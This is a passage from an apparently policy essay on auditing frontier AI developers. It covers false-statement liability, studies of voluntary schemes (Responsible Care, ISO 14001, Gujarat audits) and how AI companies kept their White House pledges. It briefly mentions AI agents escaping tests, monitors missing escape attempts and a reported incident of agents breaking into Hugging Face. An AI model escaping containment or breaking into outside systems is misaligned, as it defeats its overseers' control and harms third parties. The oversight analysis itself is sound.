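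Another option is to assign verifiers to developers at random, so that no developer could choose a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition meant to improve verification methods. That is a real drawback, but verifiers could compete for public research money or for a larger share of the random assignments. Losing some competition seems justified when the certificate also limits what victims can recover.

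Protection from lawsuits makes the quality of verification more important than it is for SOC 2. A careless SOC 2 report misleads a customer, who can still sue. Under Fathom's proposal, a carelessly issued certificate could also take away part of an injured person's claim.

States have begun to build the institutions without going that far. The Transparency Coalition, which advised on several of the bills, describes two new California laws in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering AI audits. In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing, and a bill could follow in early 2027.

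None of these laws appears to protect certified developers from liability yet. The California register may affect the Illinois audit sooner, because several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California. Firms that want to audit them there will probably have to register, even though Illinois requires no licence.

### Liability for false statements

A developer can also face legal action for describing its governance falsely, even if no law required that governance. The Illinois law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The EU can fine a developer for giving the AI Office incorrect or misleading information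 in reply to a formal request.

Older, broader laws also apply. American consumer protection law prohibits deceptive claims that matter to customers' decisions, and a regulator usually does not have to prove intent to deceive. If a developer told hospitals that independent directors approved every model it sold them, and no such directors existed, the developer could be liable even without an AI statute.

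Securities law protects investors in a similar way. Under the main federal anti-fraud rule, investors must show that a statement was materially false and that the company knew this or was reckless about it. For a prospectus, the company can be liable for a material falsehood even if it was an honest mistake. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it could be liable under this stricter standard for what its prospectus said about its trust and its board committee.

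Vague claims are legally much safer for a company than specific ones. Courts often dismiss lawsuits over statements like "we take safety seriously", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. A claim that the full board reviewed a written assessment before each release is specific enough for an auditor to test, so a plaintiff could also disprove it. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer claims that nobody can audit. The EU code and the Illinois law limit this option by requiring particular statements.

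Literally true statements can also mislead, as the audit result on Pell's website might. If Pell's managers knew that the monitor missed most escape attempts, the Illinois attorney general would have a good argument that the statement was misleading. If they did not know, Pell could argue that it had relied on its auditor in good faith.

An audit can therefore help either side in a lawsuit. If an auditor tells a company that its board did not review four of its releases, the company can hardly keep advertising complete review and then claim it made an honest mistake. A clean report from an undemanding auditor, however, gives the company some evidence of good faith. This gives Pell another reason to keep its audit to five days.

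## What voluntary schemes changed in other industries and in AI

Pell, the fictional developer, has several reasons to keep its audit to five days. Researchers have spent decades studying whether real companies behave this way, mostly in industries that pollute, because pollution can be measured. Their main difficulty is that companies choose whether to join a voluntary scheme. If members pollute less than other companies, the scheme may have changed them, or companies that were already clean may have joined because they had to change little.

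### Responsible Care

The main trade association of the American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the decade. The association required every member to adopt more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

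King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members' pollution with that of other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the federal government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

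King and Lenox found that members were dirtier than similar companies when they joined. Members therefore had more room to improve, but after 1990 their yearly rate of improvement rose by less than two percentage points, while non-members' rate rose by about 11. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants, although this difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared each company only with its own record. The safest conclusion is that joining did not make companies clean up faster.

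King and Lenox suggest that the programme worked partly as a smoke screen. A company could join, do little, and point to its membership after an accident as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The programme may also have drawn attention to companies outside it and pushed them to improve, in which case comparing members with those companies would understate its benefits. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

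The six companies that signed the White House accord have a motive similar to that of the chemical companies, since a disaster at one developer would damage the reputations of all six. The accord also has no penalties, but it calls for an outside auditor, which Responsible Care did not have in its early years.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where the operators' own safety institute is widely credited with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its findings on a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, so each can monitor the others. But AI developers compete fiercely, whereas regulation limited competition between nuclear operators. The accord also gives no agency the power to shut down a developer.

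### What outside certification added

Responsible Care made outside certification mandatory from 2005. Accredited audit firms had to examine each member's headquarters and plants, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. Andrew King had argued for this kind of reform. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he lists impartial evaluation as necessary for an effective scheme, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

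*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no statistically discernible effect on emissions. The researchers compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same period. This removes any fixed difference between the two groups, such as members having been dirtier to begin with. The researchers also tried to correct for the possibility that companies joined because of something that would have changed their emissions anyway.

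A likely reason for the lack of effect is that auditors certified management systems, not emissions. A company had to set environmental goals and have a process for meeting them, but it did not have to keep pollution to any particular level (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013, an early draft of the same research). ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, since the developer sets its own limit on risk.

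Accidents are a closer comparison for AI than routine emissions. Membership may have reduced accidents even before certification. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on how the analysis accounts for companies choosing to join. But certification does not seem to have helped further. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and found that it had no significant effect on how likely or how severe accidents were.

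Certification could have had a modest benefit despite the finding of "no significant effect", because serious accidents are rare enough that chance variation can hide it. Detecting a benefit would be far harder in AI. Suppose a scheme halved each of six developers' yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 74% with the scheme and 55% without it, so ten such years would reveal very little about whether the scheme worked.

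Researchers who want to evaluate an AI scheme will therefore have to count events that happen more often, such as agents escaping from tests, alarms failing, or releases skipping a review. They will also need to find these events themselves, because companies' own counts make a careful company like Northmoor look worse.

### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) studied 3,709 American plants subject to clean air rules, 151 of which were certified to ISO 14001 by the end of 2001. It estimated that certification reduced the time a plant spent violating those rules by about 25 days a year.

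Better plants may be more likely to join, so Potoski and Prakash first estimated each plant's probability of joining from factors such as its size, earlier violations and how often inspectors had visited. They then used these estimates to adjust their comparison of certified and uncertified plants. Plants with middling records were the most likely to join.

An adjustment like this works best with a factor that affects whether a plant joins but does not directly affect whether it obeys the law. Potoski and Prakash used the plant's emissions, reasoning that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures rather than emission amounts. One could object that a plant with high emissions probably finds the rules harder to follow, although the researchers say their result does not depend on this choice.

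In the paper's simple averages, before any adjustments, certified plants were in violation 11.4% of the time and other plants 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. Most of the 25 days therefore comes from the statistical model's adjustments, and a reader who distrusts the model has reason to expect only a much smaller effect.

Other research on ISO 14001 is mixed. In *Covenants with weak swords*, a companion study of more than 3,000 plants, certified plants cut their emissions more than others. Vidovic and colleagues cite several papers that agree and one that found no link between certification and lower emissions. In *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance*, Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016) found that the effect varies by country and by type of pollution, and warned that the usual corrections for self-selection may not be good enough.

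Even the favourable result has limited relevance to frontier AI. Potoski and Prakash studied plants that had detailed rules to follow and inspectors who could find them in violation, and they do not claim that ISO 14001 would work if the law were weaker. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might similarly help a developer remember its legal duties, such as reporting a safety incident on time. It is less likely to affect decisions about training, which few legal rules cover.

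The type of harm also differs. A factory that spends 25 fewer days a year over its limit usually does less damage, but a developer that follows its release procedure on 25 more days a year could still cause a catastrophe on one of the remaining days.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the same agencies to rate complicated bundles of loans, and many of the ratings were far too high. The banks could choose between agencies, so an agency that insisted on a low rating risked losing the fee.

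*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Griffin and Tang suggesting that the agencies' poor ratings weren't due only to a lack of understanding. At one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged these bundles more accurately than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

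They also cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

These findings imply that training more experts would not be enough in AI auditing, because an audit firm could employ excellent ones and still let the people who manage the client relationship write the conclusion. Strobl and Xia's comparison also supports the concern about audit firms that depend on a few frontier developers and, unlike AIUC, have no insurance claims to pay.

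Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have a better incentive because they have a reputation to lose, but point out that recent American history suggests this is not enough without oversight. The credit rating market was already very concentrated in 2008. Ratings could also be tested against outcomes, since every bond eventually either pays or defaults. AI audits may lack such a test, because a developer could take a reckless risk for years without consequences, leaving its auditor's reputation intact.

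### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and the larger companies must also get an auditor's opinion on those controls. These requirements are the closest American law comes to mandating the governance audits that AI companies now buy voluntarily, although they cover only the accuracy of the accounts.

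The effect of the compulsory audits of controls on companies' conduct is hard to isolate, because Congress introduced them together with criminal penalties for executives who certify false accounts and a new body to inspect auditors. Smaller companies that do not need the auditor's opinion offer a comparison, but they differ from large ones in many other ways. The number of reported weaknesses is also ambiguous, since it can rise because controls have got worse or because auditors have started to look. Anyone evaluating the Illinois audits after 2028 will face all of these problems and have only a handful of companies to study.

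The Act's design is easier to learn from. As Duflo and colleagues note, the body that inspects auditors can decide which of them may audit listed companies, and can investigate and fine them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. The Act also limits the other services that auditors can sell to their clients, and makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. But companies still pay their own auditors, and Congress did not make them change audit firms regularly, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of this.

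### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new licence every two years, and could lose the licence for filing false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But under these rules, the factory chose and paid the auditor.

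The factories, the auditors and the regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile factory, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost around 40,000 rupees ($800), but factories paid an average of 24,000. At that price, many auditors could not have taken all the required measurements. Very cheap SOC 2 reports with identical test results raise a similar suspicion that the auditors did not do all the required testing.

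#### Design

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for 2009 and 2010. Because the assignment was random, better factories could not skew the results by volunteering.

The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
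- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also took pollution readings at factories under the old rules. This let the researchers compare what auditors had reported with actual pollution in both groups. They measured pollution again about six months after the last audits.

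#### Effect on the auditors

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

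The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the factories with the new rules. The improvement therefore came from changing what the same firms had to gain by lying, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Auditors still misreported some readings under the new rules. Their particle readings were just below the limit 39% of the time, compared with 14% for the repeat readings.

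#### Effect on pollution

Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

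Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the way the regulator punished violations. When a factory exceeded a limit by more than ten times, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For factories less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%. Honest reports were dangerous for the worst polluters, so they cut their pollution, while the others had less to fear and mostly carried on as before.

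The researchers tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per factory, based on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. The experiment also lasted only two years. With more time, the factories might have found ways to bribe the people who did the repeat readings.

### What AI companies could copy from Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, because reported pollution rose sharply when those payments began. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep the extra money without doing better work. An auditor whom the factory can replace still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even if someone rechecks a few of the readings.

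| Change in Gujarat | Version for frontier AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An outside body draws each developer's auditor from an approved list and fixes the term at three years | Few qualified firms, some with conflicts of interest |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Developers pay into a fund in advance, and the fund pays the auditor | Someone has to set a fee that covers the work |
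| Repeat readings | A second team repeats part of the audit without notice | Many questions about governance have no single right answer |
| Pay for accuracy | A bonus for finding faults that someone planted | The developer has to permit harmless faults in its systems |

The central fund would be the easiest to copy, since the accord's signatories could set one up at their regular meetings. Random assignment would be harder because a new auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest auditor terms of more than one year for clients this complicated.

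The repeat checks would need the most adaptation. In Gujarat, a team could audit up to 15 factories and visit each three times a year. With a 20% chance of a repeat after each of those 45 visits, the team could be practically certain that someone would check its work. At the same rate, an AI auditor that audited two clients once a year each would have only a 36% chance of being checked at all that year. With so few developers, the second team should check every audit.

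Such checks would work well for facts that two auditors can establish independently. If Pell's auditor reports that the monitoring software works, the second team could stage its own escape attempts the following week, as Northmoor's auditor did. It could also compare release dates with the dates of safety reviews. But it could not repeat a board meeting, and two honest auditors may disagree about what the minutes show. A bonus for agreeing with the second team would therefore mainly teach auditors to give the conventional reading.

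Planted faults avoid part of this problem because whoever plants them knows in advance what the auditor should find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. With the board committee's permission, a trusted engineer could switch off one alarm in a test environment or leave a safety assessment out of the directors' papers. An auditor who found neither would have to explain why.

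These changes would make audits more accurate, but in Gujarat they changed factories' conduct mostly where the regulator punished the offence severely. The Illinois penalties are tiny compared with what a long delay could cost a developer. AI companies that copied only the four changes would probably get accurate audit reports and keep taking the same risks, unless customers or directors acted on the reports.

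### How AI companies kept their earlier pledges

AI companies had already made promises to the White House before the accord of 2026. In 2023 companies made eight voluntary commitments, including one to protect their model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept these commitments. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric and awarded points for behaviour that the companies had publicly disclosed.

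The companies scored 53% on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. Scores were particularly low on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%, so the low average was mostly due to companies that had disclosed nothing that counted.

A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about its security would score zero on this rubric, the same as a company with no protection. Companies have good reasons not to tell thieves how their security works, so security is one of the commitments that would benefit most from attestation. An auditor could inspect the controls in private and publish only the conclusion. The researchers recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a way that others can verify.

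The scores also cannot show what the pledges changed, because the study has no comparison group like the non-member plants that King and Lenox used. A company may have scored well for things it would have done without a pledge. A high score for disclosure is also little assurance that a company can contain its systems and avoid accidents. OpenAI came first in 2025, and in July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, though one incident proves little about the ranking.

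At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made commitments that are in some ways easier to score. They promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and anyone can check whether a company has published one and when. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Outsiders can score that promise only if a model reaches a threshold and they learn of it, and the company itself measures whether a model has reached one.
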